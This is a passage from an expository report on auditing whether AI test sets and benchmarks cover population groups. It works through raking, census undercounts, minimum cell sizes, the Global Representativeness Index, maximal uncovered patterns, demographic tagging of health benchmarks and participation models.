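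Even repeated surveys may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey from October, asks about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Epoch AI warns that such changes in wording may affect the answers.

### People who never reach the logs

Usage data can show that a group is small among current users, but not how many of its members tried to become users and failed. OpenAI's usage data omits countries where it does not offer ChatGPT. OpenAI found in one analysis that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. That analysis excludes accounts that sent no messages in their first 28 days, so someone who signed up, could not follow the instructions and never returned does not affect the result.

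Suppose the chatbot's logs contain 1,000 active users who are older minority-language speakers. Perhaps 1,000 people tried it and all stayed, or perhaps 20,000 tried it and 19,000 left. If the company keeps records of dormant accounts, it can tell these cases apart, though it still won't know why people left. It has no record of people who gave up before creating an account or never had a suitable device.

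Filling this gap from the behaviour of people who have access is risky. Misra and colleagues estimate that 12% of working-age Zambians use AI, or 34% of those online. From this and similar figures for 14 other countries with low internet access, they infer that the main barrier is access rather than lack of demand. But people already online in such countries are probably richer and better educated than the rest, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what others would do. Misra and colleagues also note that newly connected people may differ from early adopters.

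A probability survey can include people who don't use AI. In an Ipsos survey, 49% of Americans said they had not used AI that week. The data include their ages and incomes, so a researcher can compare them with users.

### Building cells from separate totals

A source may cover the right characteristics but report each one separately. Suppose the census in the chatbot's country shows that 75% of adults are under 65 and 25% are 65 or older, and that 80% speak the majority language and 20% the minority language. These totals do not determine the share of adults who are both 65 or older and minority-language speakers. That share could be anywhere from 0%, if every minority-language speaker were under 65, to 20%, if all of them were 65 or older.

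Raking, or iterative proportional fitting, produces a single estimate from the totals and a starting table that contains both characteristics. Suppose the company finds an old survey with such a table. It first scales the age groups to match the census, then scales the language groups. The second step changes the age totals slightly, so the company repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

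| Group | Old survey | After matching age | After matching language | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64, majority language | 50.0% | 57.7% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| Aged 65 or over, majority language | 20.0% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 17.0% |
| Aged 18–64, minority language | 15.0% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| Aged 65 or over, minority language | 15.0% | 10.7% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

In the old survey, 35% of adults were 65 or over. The census total is 25%, so the first step multiplies both older groups by 25/35. Minority-language speakers then make up 28.0% instead of 20%, and the second step multiplies both minority-language groups by 20/28.0.

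The final table matches both census totals, but it gives 8% for a cell whose true share is 5%. The error comes from the old survey. Scaling a whole age or language group doesn't change the odds ratio, which measures how strongly age and language are associated, so it is (50 × 15) / (20 × 15) = 2.5 before and after raking. Raking therefore gives the true shares only if the association in the starting table still holds in the population. If the company had started from four equal cells, with an odds ratio of 1, raking would have produced the true shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, but only because age and language are unrelated in this country. Both results match the separate totals, so the company would need a recent source that records both characteristics together to choose between them.

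The company should never use its own test set as the starting table for raking. Raking multiplies each cell by a factor, so the older minority-language cell, which has no testers, would stay at zero. The result would match the census totals by assigning 55% to younger majority-language speakers, 25% to older majority-language speakers and 20% to younger minority-language speakers, and the uncovered share would appear to be 0%.

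### Test records without personal characteristics

Population shares are of little use if the company doesn't know who its testers were. Records taken from logs often lack age and language, but the company can try several ways to recover them.

Asking people directly is the simplest method, although some will decline and others will answer carelessly. Epoch AI and Ipsos included an invented service called Clarity AI in their lists, and Epoch AI later removed 25 of the 2,021 respondents from the first March survey because they claimed to use or subscribe to it. At that rate, about 25 of the chatbot's 2,000 testers would answer carelessly. If just three of them ticked both "65 or over" and "minority language", the empty cell would appear to contain three testers.

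Linkage matches test records to information held elsewhere, so people don't have to be asked for it again. Epoch AI, for instance, took household income from the profiles that Ipsos kept for its panel. Linkage requires something that identifies the person in both files, so a leak of the combined file would expose more than a leak of either one. It also fails for people who are missing from the other file. Ferreira and Goyeneche note that in Uruguay, poorer people and informal workers are more likely to be missing from government registers.

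Inferring users' groups from their names or locations needs no cooperation from them, but it means guessing at things they did not choose to disclose. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes gender inferred from first names as a "best approximation" and gives no error rate. The company infers location from internet addresses, and the result can be wrong when people use a virtual private network. Such errors matter most for small groups. If a method wrongly assigned 2% of the chatbot's testers to the older minority-language group, that cell would appear to hold 40 people when it holds none.

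A language model can also tag records by user group from clues in the text, as researchers have done with health benchmarks, but the tag may describe the patient rather than the user. Most people never mention their age, and those who do may not be typical. OpenAI uses a language model to classify messages by topic, after removing personal information that could have served as clues. The company checked the labels against human judgments on WildChat, where proficient users are overrepresented, so the labels may be less accurate for beginners.

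Privacy protections also limit what outsiders can learn about small groups. OpenAI (2026) publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups, adds random noise to its statistics, and excludes people who opted out of having their data used for training. As a result, a developer has the least information about the groups it is most likely to have missed.

### Errors in the census itself

Census figures can be wrong, though a developer may treat them as the truth. Uruguay's 2023 census missed about one person in ten. Ferreira and Goyeneche report that it missed 14–15% of people aged 25–35, and that the share missed in rural areas was about twice the national average. The estimate of how many people the census missed comes mainly from a post-enumeration survey, a second count taken in a sample of places.

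The government records used to complete the count tended to place missing rural residents in towns. The combined figures implied that the census had missed under 4% of people in scattered rural areas, whereas the survey and field reports suggested about 20%. The statistical office also tried filling in absent households by copying answers from similar households it had counted. This barely changed the results, because the copied answers came from the kind of people the census had already reached.

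The office then weighted the counted households to make up for those that enumerators had missed. Enumerators were required to visit every household that answered online, to link its questionnaire to a dwelling. In each of about 4,500 small areas, the office calculated the share of these households that enumerators had reached, and assumed that they had reached the same share of other households. If the share was 80%, each counted household in that area received a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The office capped these weights at 2.5, so it undercorrected any area where enumerators had missed more than 60% of households. It then adjusted the weights to match population totals by sex, age and region.

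After weighting, the estimated share of people in informal settlements rose from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the rural share rose from 4.1% to 5.0%. These increases fit the evidence that the census had missed poorer and rural people, but their size is less certain. The method assumes that the people missed in an area resemble those counted there. Low success in linking online households may also reflect how people use the internet rather than how hard they are to reach. Ferreira and Goyeneche call the method "doubly robust" because it works if either of its two statistical models is correct, but both could be wrong. The totals used in the final adjustment also depend partly on the same government records.

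Weighting a new survey to faulty totals from another source reproduces the errors in those totals. Ipsos, for example, took its demographic totals from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey. A federal committee had documented that survey's undercoverage of Hispanic men in 1990.

For the chatbot company, an undercount like Uruguay's would probably be a modest problem. If the census missed 20% of older minority-language speakers and 10% of everyone else, it would put the group at 4.5% of adults instead of 5%. The outdated survey used for raking caused a larger error, raising the estimate to 8%. An undercount matters more for a group the census misses almost entirely, because the group's cell will look too small to be worth testing.

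## Counting the groups that are absent or too thin

Once the chatbot company has the population shares, it can check its 2,000 testers against them. It chooses which characteristics to compare, combines them into cells, sets a minimum number of people per cell, and compares each cell's share of the testers with its share of the population.

A characteristic belongs in the table if the model might work differently for people who differ in it, and if both the test records and the outside data contain it. The table has to cross these characteristics because a test set can cover each one separately and still miss a combination. The chatbot's testers include 300 people aged 65 or over and 100 minority-language speakers, so counting by age or language alone shows no gap, but the crossed table shows that nobody is in both groups.

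Each added characteristic multiplies the number of cells. If the company also split its testers by two genders, four regions and three levels of education, its 4 cells would become 96, with an average of 21 testers in each.

Some groups cannot be counted because nobody recorded them. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined six public collections of heart ultrasound scans. For two of the collections, they checked the hospital records, which listed sex only as male or female, so they could not count transgender or intersex patients. Vague codes also hide groups. In one collection, patients previously listed under "other" were mostly Asian or of unspecified ethnicity.

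### Setting a minimum count

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) withholds a percentage from its reports if it is based on fewer than 30 people. NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates* applies this rule to both the actual number of people and the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision. The agency also withholds any percentage whose 95% confidence interval is 30 or more percentage points wide.

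The second rule can be stricter. If the chatbot answered 24 of 30 people correctly, its measured accuracy for the group would be 80%, but the exact confidence interval would run from about 61% to 92%. That interval is 31 points wide, so the group would meet the minimum size but its accuracy estimate would still be too imprecise.

Feeney and colleagues took a published model that grades a heart-valve disease and tested it on three ready-made test sets. The sets held five, four and four scans from Black patients, well below the minimum. The model's accuracy for these patients was 33%, 83% and 67%, and the confidence interval for the average ran from 0% to 100%. Although every set included Black patients, the results give almost no information about how well the model works for them.

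It is also safer for the company to count people than records, because several records from one person tell an auditor less than the same number from different people. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, compares error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. In its diabetes data, one racial group qualified with 31 hospital encounters that led to readmission, but those encounters came from only 24 patients.

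Thirty people are enough for a rough estimate but far too few to detect a modest gap between groups. The company would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 80% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor who finds no significant gap in a small group has therefore learned little. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) lists three explanations for a clean audit, all of which give the same printed result: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

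The group size needed also depends on how common the outcome is. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated when an auditor can detect that a yes-or-no decision system disadvantages a group. If the system refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals to show a statistically significant disadvantage. If it refuses 90% of applicants, even a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 people to show one.

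A minimum of 30 is therefore only the threshold for reporting a figure. Three of the chatbot's four cells meet it. One of these, younger minority-language speakers, has 100 people, but a proportional sample would contain 300. Detecting such a shortfall requires the population shares.

### Total variation distance and the GRI

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of shares are. For each cell, subtract the population share from the test share and ignore the sign. Add up the results and halve the total, because every person too many in one cell is a person too few in another. With *p* for a cell's share of the test set and *q* for its share of the population:

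TVD = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) subtract this distance from 1 to get their index, the GRI. A score of 1 means the sample matches the population exactly, and a score of 0 means the two share no cells.

| Group | Test set | Population | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64, majority language | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Aged 65 or over, majority language | 15% | 20% | −5 |
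| Aged 18–64, minority language | 5% | 15% | −10 |
| Aged 65 or over, minority language | 0% | 5% | −5 |

The absolute differences add up to 40 points, so the distance is 0.20 and the GRI is 0.80. The company would have to replace 400 of its 2,000 testers with people from other cells to match the population. A random draw of 2,000 people from the population would typically have a GRI of about 0.99.

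Hadfield and Konya call scores from 0.6 to 0.8 "good" and scores from 0.8 to 1 "excellent", so the chatbot's test set is on the border between the two even though it leaves one adult in twenty uncovered. The score would be the same if the company had tested 1,600, 200, 100 and 100 people in the four cells, with none left empty. It would rise to 0.95 if the company tested the three covered groups in their true proportions and still tested no older minority-language speakers, so a developer can greatly improve its GRI without testing anyone from the missing group.

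The uncovered share of the population cannot exceed 1 minus the GRI, because an empty cell's whole population share counts towards the distance. A score of 0.80 therefore means that at most 20% of the population was uncovered, but from the score alone, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

### Counting cells or counting people

Hadfield and Konya add a second measure, the Diversity Score, which is the fraction of cells that have at least one person in the sample. For a sample of *N* people, they include only cells whose population share is greater than 1/*N*, meaning that a proportional sample would contain more than one person from each.

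All four of the chatbot's cells are large enough to count, and three contain testers, so the Diversity Score is 0.75. The score gives every qualifying cell the same weight, however many people belong to it, so it would also be 0.75 if the company had missed younger majority-language speakers instead, even though the uncovered share would then be 60% rather than 5%. One tester is enough to fill a cell, so the score can be 1 even when cells are as thin as those in the heart scans.

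The two scores can differ widely in real surveys. The project's website, Global Representativeness Index, gives results for a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 35 countries. Divided by country, gender and age, the survey has a Diversity Score of 0.996 but a GRI of 0.476. The Diversity Score is high because the survey reached almost every cell. The GRI is much lower because the survey interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, whether in India or Singapore, so its proportions are far from those of the combined population.

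The same survey has a Diversity Score of 0.524 when divided by country and by urban or rural residence, and 29% of the population is uncovered. This is because in the 15 countries where Pew interviewed people by phone or online, the data do not record whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Pew may have interviewed many rural residents there, but their cells are still empty. Before recruiting anyone to fill an empty cell, a developer should check whether the data lack those people or only the information needed to classify them.

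Latinobarómetro, a survey of 17 Latin American countries, scores 0.873 on the GRI for religion, although its data contain only four of the seven religious categories, a Diversity Score of 0.571. The website calls this an accurate reflection of a mostly Christian region. That is too generous, because the Diversity Score counts only categories large enough for a proportional sample of the survey's size to include at least one person. The GRI is high despite the missing groups because they are small.

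The 1/*N* rule also excludes small groups. Hadfield and Konya divide the world by country, gender and age into 2,699 cells. Fewer than 1,000 of them can each hold more than a thousandth of the world's population, so the Diversity Score for a sample of 1,000 people leaves out at least 1,700 cells. A larger sample brings more cells into the calculation, and the score can fall if the sample includes no one from those cells.

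### Scores from seven survey waves

Hadfield and Konya applied the GRI to seven waves of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that recruits roughly 1,000 people per wave from 50 to 70 countries. The waves scored between 0.329 and 0.361 by country, gender and age, with a mean of 0.342. Taken at face value, these scores mean that about two-thirds of each sample was in the wrong country, gender and age groups.

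No sample of that size could have scored 1, because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 cells. To find the best attainable score, Hadfield and Konya simulated samples that matched the population as closely as whole numbers of people allow. These samples scored an average of 0.792 with 1,000 people and 0.873 with 2,000. Global Dialogues reached about 43% of the best attainable score, so better recruitment could still raise its score substantially.

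Scores also depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides the population. The same seven waves averaged 0.99 when divided by gender alone and 0.83 when divided by continent. A developer could raise its score by choosing broad categories, so a GRI means little without the list of cells used to calculate it.

A large sample doesn't guarantee a high score either. The World Values Survey averaged about 57,600 people per wave, but its mean score by country, gender and age was only 0.195, because each wave covered about 40 countries and left every cell for the other countries empty. Its large sample does give far more precise estimates for the countries it covers. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend publishing the effective sample size next to the GRI.

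Small choices in the calculation can also change the score. The Global Representativeness Index home page lists scores by country, gender and age for the first six waves that range from 0.282 to 0.374, none of which matches the score in the paper. The page's scores for gender and continent are identical to the paper's, so the respondents are probably the same and the difference probably comes from how the calculation matched countries or age groups to the population data. A developer who reports a GRI should publish the population table and code with it.

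### Chance or exclusion

A cell can be empty because of bad luck, and a short calculation shows how plausible that is. If a group makes up a share *s* of the population, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − *s*. If the draws are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability:

(1 − *s*)^*n*

For the older minority-language speakers, this is 0.95 to the power of 2,000, or about 3 in 10^45. It can be much larger for smaller groups.

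| Group's share of the population | Expected number in 2,000 random draws | Chance of drawing none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | practically zero |
| 0.5% | 10 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.15% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.05% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 82% |

As a rule of thumb, an empty cell is suspicious if a fair sample would put at least three people in it on average. In a sample of 2,000, that means a group that makes up at least 0.15% of the population. The Diversity Score uses a cut-off of one expected person, but a fair sample would leave a cell at that cut-off empty more than a third of the time.

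When the company checks many cells at once, some may be empty by chance. Suppose it divides the population into 400 cells, each with 0.25% of the people. A fair draw of 2,000 people would miss any particular cell only 0.7% of the time, but it would leave two or three of the 400 cells empty on average. One empty cell would therefore be no evidence of exclusion, but 30 would be strong evidence.

The draws must also be independent. If the 2,000 questions had come from 200 people who asked ten each, the company would need to set *n* to 200. The chance of missing a 5% group would then be about 1 in 28,000, which is still tiny but far larger than before.

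A similar check works for thin cells. A random draw of 2,000 would contain about 300 younger minority-language speakers, with a standard deviation of 16. The company's 100 are more than twelve standard deviations below that, so chance did not cause this shortage either.

After ruling out luck, the company still has to check its record of recruitment filters to find out whether a group had no chance of entering the test or only a very small one.

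### Maximal uncovered patterns

When there are many characteristics, a list of every thin cell becomes unmanageable, and most of it is repetition. If a test set contains no one over 80, it also contains no women over 80, no rural women over 80, and so on. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, devised a way to report only the broadest gaps. They focused mainly on training data, but the method works equally well on test data.

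They define a pattern as fixing some characteristics and leaving the others open, such as "minority language, any age". A pattern is uncovered if fewer records match it than a chosen threshold. An uncovered pattern is maximal if it would reach the threshold whichever one of its fixed characteristics was left open. The chatbot's two characteristics give nine patterns.

| Age | Language | Testers |
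|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 2,000 |
| 18–64 | Any | 1,700 |
| 65 or over | Any | 300 |
| Any | Majority | 1,900 |
| Any | Minority | 100 |
| 18–64 | Majority | 1,600 |
| 65 or over | Majority | 300 |
| 18–64 | Minority | 100 |
| 65 or over | Minority | 0 |

At a threshold of 30, the only uncovered pattern is "65 or over, minority language". It is maximal because both broader groups meet the threshold, with 300 people aged 65 or over and 100 minority-language speakers. At a threshold of 150, minority-language speakers are uncovered both as a whole and in each of the two age groups. Only the pattern for the whole group is maximal, so the method reports one gap, "minority language", instead of three. Raising the threshold can shorten the list of gaps while making the gaps on it larger.

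A computer could count the records for every pattern, but the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A characteristic with *c* possible values contributes *c* + 1 options, since it can also be left open. Ten characteristics with five values each give 6^10 patterns, or about 60 million.

The search can skip most patterns, because fixing another characteristic never increases the number of matching records. One of the paper's algorithms starts from the most general pattern and works down, abandoning a branch as soon as its count falls below the threshold. Another starts from the fully specified cells and adds their counts on the way up. A third, DeepDiver, searches downward until it finds an uncovered pattern, climbs back to a maximal one, and rules out everything directly above and below it. On a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 characteristics, all three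 finished in under two minutes.

No algorithm can be fast in every case, because the list of answers can be very long. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with an artificial data set of *n* records and *n* yes-or-no characteristics, where *n* is even. The first record has "yes" only for the first characteristic, the second only for the second, and so on. The threshold is *n*/2 + 1.

Fixing any one characteristic at "yes" leaves a single matching record, which gives *n* maximal uncovered patterns. Each characteristic fixed at "no" removes one record, so fixing half of them at "no" leaves *n*/2 records, one short of the threshold. Dropping any one of those conditions restores a record and meets the threshold, so each way of choosing half the characteristics gives another maximal uncovered pattern. There are 6 such choices with 4 characteristics, 252 with 10, and 184,756 with 20. Adding two characteristics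 multiplies the number by nearly four, so it grows exponentially.

### The COMPAS pattern audit

The list is shorter than this in real data, but it can still be long. Asudeh and colleagues searched the records of 6,889 people in COMPAS, the US criminal risk score dataset that Simson and colleagues used to study the treatment of small racial groups. They used sex, four age bands, four racial groups and seven kinds of marital status, which give 224 cells and 600 patterns. Each value of each characteristic met the threshold of 10 records on its own, but the search still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns. Of these, 19 combined two characteristics, 23 combined three and 23 combined all four.

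One of the 19 groups was widowed Hispanic people. The data contained only two, both of whom had offended repeatedly, so a model trained on those records could learn to predict that every widowed Hispanic defendant would reoffend. Asudeh and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on data without Hispanic women predicted reoffending poorly for them.

Some of the 65 gaps may not matter. The marital status "unknown" is not a group of people, and few people under 20 are widowed or divorced. When Asudeh and colleagues chose which extra records to collect, they excluded people of unknown marital status and anyone under 20 who was not single. Someone who knows the population has to make these decisions, because nobody can tell from the counts alone whether a combination is impossible or was neglected.

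The audit cannot detect a shortage of Native American or Asian defendants, because it puts everyone who is not African-American, white or Hispanic into "other races". Its threshold of 10 is also low. The paper cites a rule of thumb of about 30, and some of the combinations that passed might have failed at that threshold.

The method also doesn't account for population shares. Two widowed Hispanic people among 6,889 might match the group's share of the population, or the data might have missed dozens. In both cases the data provide too little evidence about the group, and the developer needs to deliberately recruit more members. If the group is underrepresented, the developer also needs to find out what kept its members out of the data.

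### Who appears in health benchmarks

Unlike the chatbot company, which knows its testers' ages and languages, someone who relies on a public benchmark usually has only the text of the questions. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from that text what kinds of people and problems six public health benchmarks cover. They began with 20,034 questions and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals, leaving 18,707.

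OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tagged most of the questions on 16 fields, including age group, medical topic, urgency and what the user wanted. Simple rules tagged the questions in two sets built from synthetic Fitbit case studies, which follow a fixed format. By this count, 4.6% of the questions were about adults aged 65 or over and 6.4% were about children.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Questions | Tagged 65 or over | Tagged as children |
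|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | Web searches | 3,173 | 2 | 67 |
| MashQA | Web searches | 3,490 | 13 | 180 |
| MedRedQA | Posts on a medical forum | 5,081 | 117 | 570 |
| HealthBench | Simulated conversations | 3,692 | 70 | 373 |
| Fitbit sleep and fitness | Synthetic case studies | 3,271 | 659 | 0 |
| All | | 18,707 | 861 | 1,190 |

Other subjects were even rarer. Self-harm came up in 36 questions and suicidal thoughts in 73, together under 0.7% of the total. Malaria appeared in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25. The purpose of 5.5% of questions was to manage a chronic disease, and only 0.6% contained text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary. English questions made up 96.4% of the total.

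Rajkomar and colleagues checked the tags first by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tag 4,967 of the HealthBench questions with the same instructions. The two models agreed on 90.0% of tags overall and on 98.6% of the age tags. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 overall and 0.95 for age. Two physicians then reviewed 80 questions and judged about 97% of the tags reasonable. They rated only urgency, purpose and topic, so nobody checked the age tags against human judgment.

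The high agreement on age is also limited evidence that the models can identify age groups. The paper's detailed table labels 89.0% of all questions "adult (age unspecified)". If both models assign "adult" whenever a question gives no clue about age, they will agree almost perfectly even if the people asking differ widely in age. Half the questions in HealthSearchQA are seven words or shorter, and people seldom mention their age in a search that short. A man of 75 who types "what causes swollen ankles" would count as an adult of unspecified age.

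The 4.6% is therefore the share of questions with a visible sign of old age, and the share asked by older people could be much higher. The Fitbit cases state an age, so the 2,612 of them tagged "adult" do describe people under 65. If every other question tagged "adult" came from an older person, the older share would be about 80%. That is an absurd estimate, but the tags alone don't rule it out.

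In another respect, the 4.6% overstates coverage. Of the 861 questions tagged 65 or over, 659 come from the Fitbit sets, whose makers turned each sleep case into three prompts and each fitness case into five. Those 659 prompts therefore describe only 189 synthetic people, and all of them are about sleep or exercise. In the other four benchmarks, only 202 of 15,436 questions (1.3%) show any sign of an older patient.

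The study also found 261 questions about a user's parent and 532 about a user's child, so the tagged age was not always the user's.

Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks neglect the people who most need care. Americans aged 65 or over make 550 visits to doctors' offices per 100 people each year, against 173 for those aged 18 to 44. Chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits, seven times their share of the benchmark questions. Rajkomar and colleagues call this comparison approximate. Doctor visits are a poor guide to what people ask chatbots, because someone may have to see a doctor to renew a blood pressure prescription but has no reason to book an appointment out of curiosity about vitamins. Older people also use chatbots less than the young.

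Data on chatbot use, however, give no sign that the benchmarks contain too few questions about symptoms and managing a condition. The paper cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned a user's own symptoms or the management of a condition. In the benchmarks, checking symptoms and managing chronic disease together make up about 30% of questions, though the categories may not match exactly.

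For suicidal thoughts, the number of benchmark questions matters more than their share. Even if such questions are rare in real use, a wrong answer could lead to a death, so a developer needs enough of them to measure performance. Of the 73 in the study, 62 were forum posts and only 9 came from HealthBench and the Fitbit sets. That is well short of 30, so a developer cannot use these benchmarks to measure how reliably a chatbot handles a suicidal user in conversation.

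No such count is possible for older users unless whoever collects the questions also records each person's age.

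## Finding gaps across many characteristics at once

With dozens of characteristics, a test of 2,000 people leaves almost every combination of them empty, so a developer can't tell real gaps from those in any small sample by counting the people in each combination. Continuous characteristics such as income make this worse, since few people share exactly the same value. Instead, the developer can estimate how likely each kind of person was to enter the test, using information from people with similar characteristics.

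To find gaps across many characteristics at once, the developer pools the test records with a reference sample, usually a probability survey of the target population that recorded the same characteristics, and fits a model that predicts from those characteristics which source a record came from. Where the model assigns a probability close to 1 that a record came from the reference sample, the population includes people with those characteristics but the test has few or none.

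### Participation models and density ratios

Statisticians call this a participation model. They usually fit one in order to weight each respondent by the inverse of their chance of taking part, but the same estimates can reveal gaps. Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023), in *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples*, give the formula behind it. For people with a given set of characteristics, let *t* be the chance of entering the test, *r* the chance of entering the reference sample, and *m* the probability that a pooled record comes from the test. Each such person in the population contributes on average *t* test records and *r* reference records to the pool, so:

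*m* = *t* / (*t* + *r*), and therefore *t* = *r* × *m* / (1 − *m*)

The formula allows for people who appear in both samples, so the developer does not have to find and remove them.

The density ratio is *t* divided by its average over the whole population, which makes it a relative chance of inclusion. It equals a group's share of the test set divided by its share of the population. Suppose the chatbot company obtains a survey of 2,000 adults drawn at random.

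| Group | Test records | Reference records | *m* | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64, majority language | 1,600 | 1,200 | 57% | 1.33 |
| Aged 65 or over, majority language | 300 | 400 | 43% | 0.75 |
| Aged 18–64, minority language | 100 | 300 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Aged 65 or over, minority language | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The two samples are the same size and every adult had the same chance of entering the survey, so the density ratio is *m* / (1 − *m*).

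Many surveys oversample small groups, so the company needs to use the survey weights. If minority-language speakers had twice the usual chance of selection, the survey would contain 600 younger and 200 older ones. Without the weights, the company would estimate that the younger group makes up 25% of adults instead of 15%, and that the group's density ratio is 0.20 instead of 0.33. A person's survey weight is 1/*r*, where *r* is their chance of selection relative to the usual chance. Each minority-language speaker therefore counts half as much as each majority-language speaker, which restores the correct density ratio.

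The reference sample must also reach the people whom the test missed. If the survey had also left out older minority-language speakers, the pooled data would not include them at all. Beresovsky and colleagues extend the formula to samples with incomplete frames by multiplying *t* and *r* by coverage probabilities, such as the chance of having broadband or a postal address. This still assumes that both probabilities are above zero, which they acknowledge may be false for hard-to-reach groups. For groups that the design leaves out entirely, they repeat another statistician's advice to exclude them from the population under study. A developer that does so should name the excluded groups, because its results no longer apply to them.

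### How a smooth model hides a hole

The table shows a zero for the fourth group because it treats each group separately. With dozens of characteristics, a model has to share information between groups. Analysts usually use logistic regression, which does this by multiplying the odds by a fixed factor for each characteristic, unless they add terms for combinations of characteristics.

In the chatbot's data, being 65 or over lowers the density ratio from 1.33 to 0.75, a factor of 0.56. Speaking the minority language lowers it from 1.33 to 0.33, a factor of 0.25. Multiplying 1.33 by both factors gives a density ratio of 0.19 for older people who speak the minority language. A proportional sample would contain 100 of them, so the calculation predicts about 19 in the test set, but the test set has none.

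That prediction uses only the three filled cells. A logistic regression fitted to all four, including the empty one, still gives a ratio of 0.14, or about 14 people. The company would conclude that the group was underrepresented and that recruiting more people through the same platform would fix this, but people in this group may be unable to join the platform.

Adding a term for the combination of age and language would solve the problem here, but 30 characteristics have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Models that penalise complexity also tend to shrink such terms, which partly hides the gap again. Beresovsky and colleagues observe that the two samples usually overlap enough for large demographic groups, but that this is harder to assume for detailed classifications. Developers most need a model for those detailed classifications.

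A simple safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with actual counts for combinations of two or three characteristics. If the model predicts 14 older minority-language speakers and the sample contains none, the model must be wrong about them, because the chance of drawing none when 14 are expected is less than one in a million.

### Dividing a population by positivity

A developer can also deal with impossible groups before fitting any model. Lu and Basu (2024) did this in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, using START, a trial that randomly assigned 1,271 people with opioid addiction to buprenorphine or methadone. Their target population was 166,270 people in US treatment records from 2021.

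The researchers first classed as unrepresented the 3,071 people, or 2% of the total, whom the trial's rules excluded because they were pregnant or under 18. For everyone else, they used a logistic regression on age, sex, race, injecting and other drug use to estimate the chance of taking part. They classed the 13,487 people with the lowest chances, 8% of the total, as underrepresented, and the remaining 90% as well represented.

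Lu and Basu fixed the well-represented share at 90% in advance, so the 8% is what remained after subtracting the 2%, not a measure of how many people the trial neglected. If they had chosen 80%, the same data would have produced an underrepresented group of 18%. They argue that being well represented is relative, since overrepresenting some people means underrepresenting others. That justifies ranking people by their chance of inclusion, but the cut-off is still arbitrary. The 2%, by contrast, comes from counting the people the trial's rules exclude.

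The 8% are also hard to describe. Lu and Basu identify 4,456 of them as Black people aged 55–64 who neither injected nor depended on other drugs, and another 1,164 as Black men in certain other age groups with the same history. The other 7,867, more than half, are listed only as "other individuals", a label too vague to help much with recruitment.

### ROOT

*Who Are We Missing?* (Parikh, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduces Rashomon Set of Optimal Trees (ROOT), a method that produces short descriptions of underrepresented groups. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's characteristics that ends in a decision about whether to keep that kind of person in the analysis.

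ROOT tries to keep the set of people for whom the estimated treatment effect has the lowest variance. A group adds a lot to the variance if few of its members joined the trial, especially if their outcomes vary widely or the treatment affects them differently from other people. A group can therefore be rare in the trial without being flagged.

ROOT recalculates the variance for the whole data set at each step, because leaving out one group changes how much every other group contributes. Most other tree-building methods can improve one branch at a time. ROOT picks a characteristic at random, splits people at the midpoint, tries keeping or dropping each side, and accepts the split only if the overall variance falls. It also makes some decisions at random to avoid settling too early on a poor solution. Several different trees may fit the data almost equally well, so ROOT grows about 5,000 and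 combines the votes of the best 5 to 15 on each kind of person. A single summary tree then approximates the result.

Parikh and colleagues also used the START trial, with 740,015 treatment admissions from 2015–2017 as the target population. They compared ROOT with simpler ways of deciding whom to leave out.

| Method | Share of target kept | Methadone's effect on relapse, in points | Standard error |
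|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 100% | −9.7 | 4.680 |
| Preset cut-off on the chance of taking part | 88.4% | −8.6 | 4.750 |
| Cut-off chosen to minimise variance | 93.8% | −10.2 | 4.676 |
| Separate decision for each profile | 88.8% | −27.7 | 4.612 |
| ROOT | 99.3% | −12.2 | 4.666 |

ROOT left out two groups: Black people who had used amphetamines but not cannabis, and Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) later used the second group as a test case for estimating effects where data are scarce. Parikh and colleagues say that ROOT significantly improved precision, but the standard error fell by only 0.3%. The descriptions of the omitted groups are more useful than that improvement. Deciding separately whether to keep each profile gave the smallest standard error but discarded many people whom the trial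 had represented well, which the researchers see as a possible sign of overfitting.

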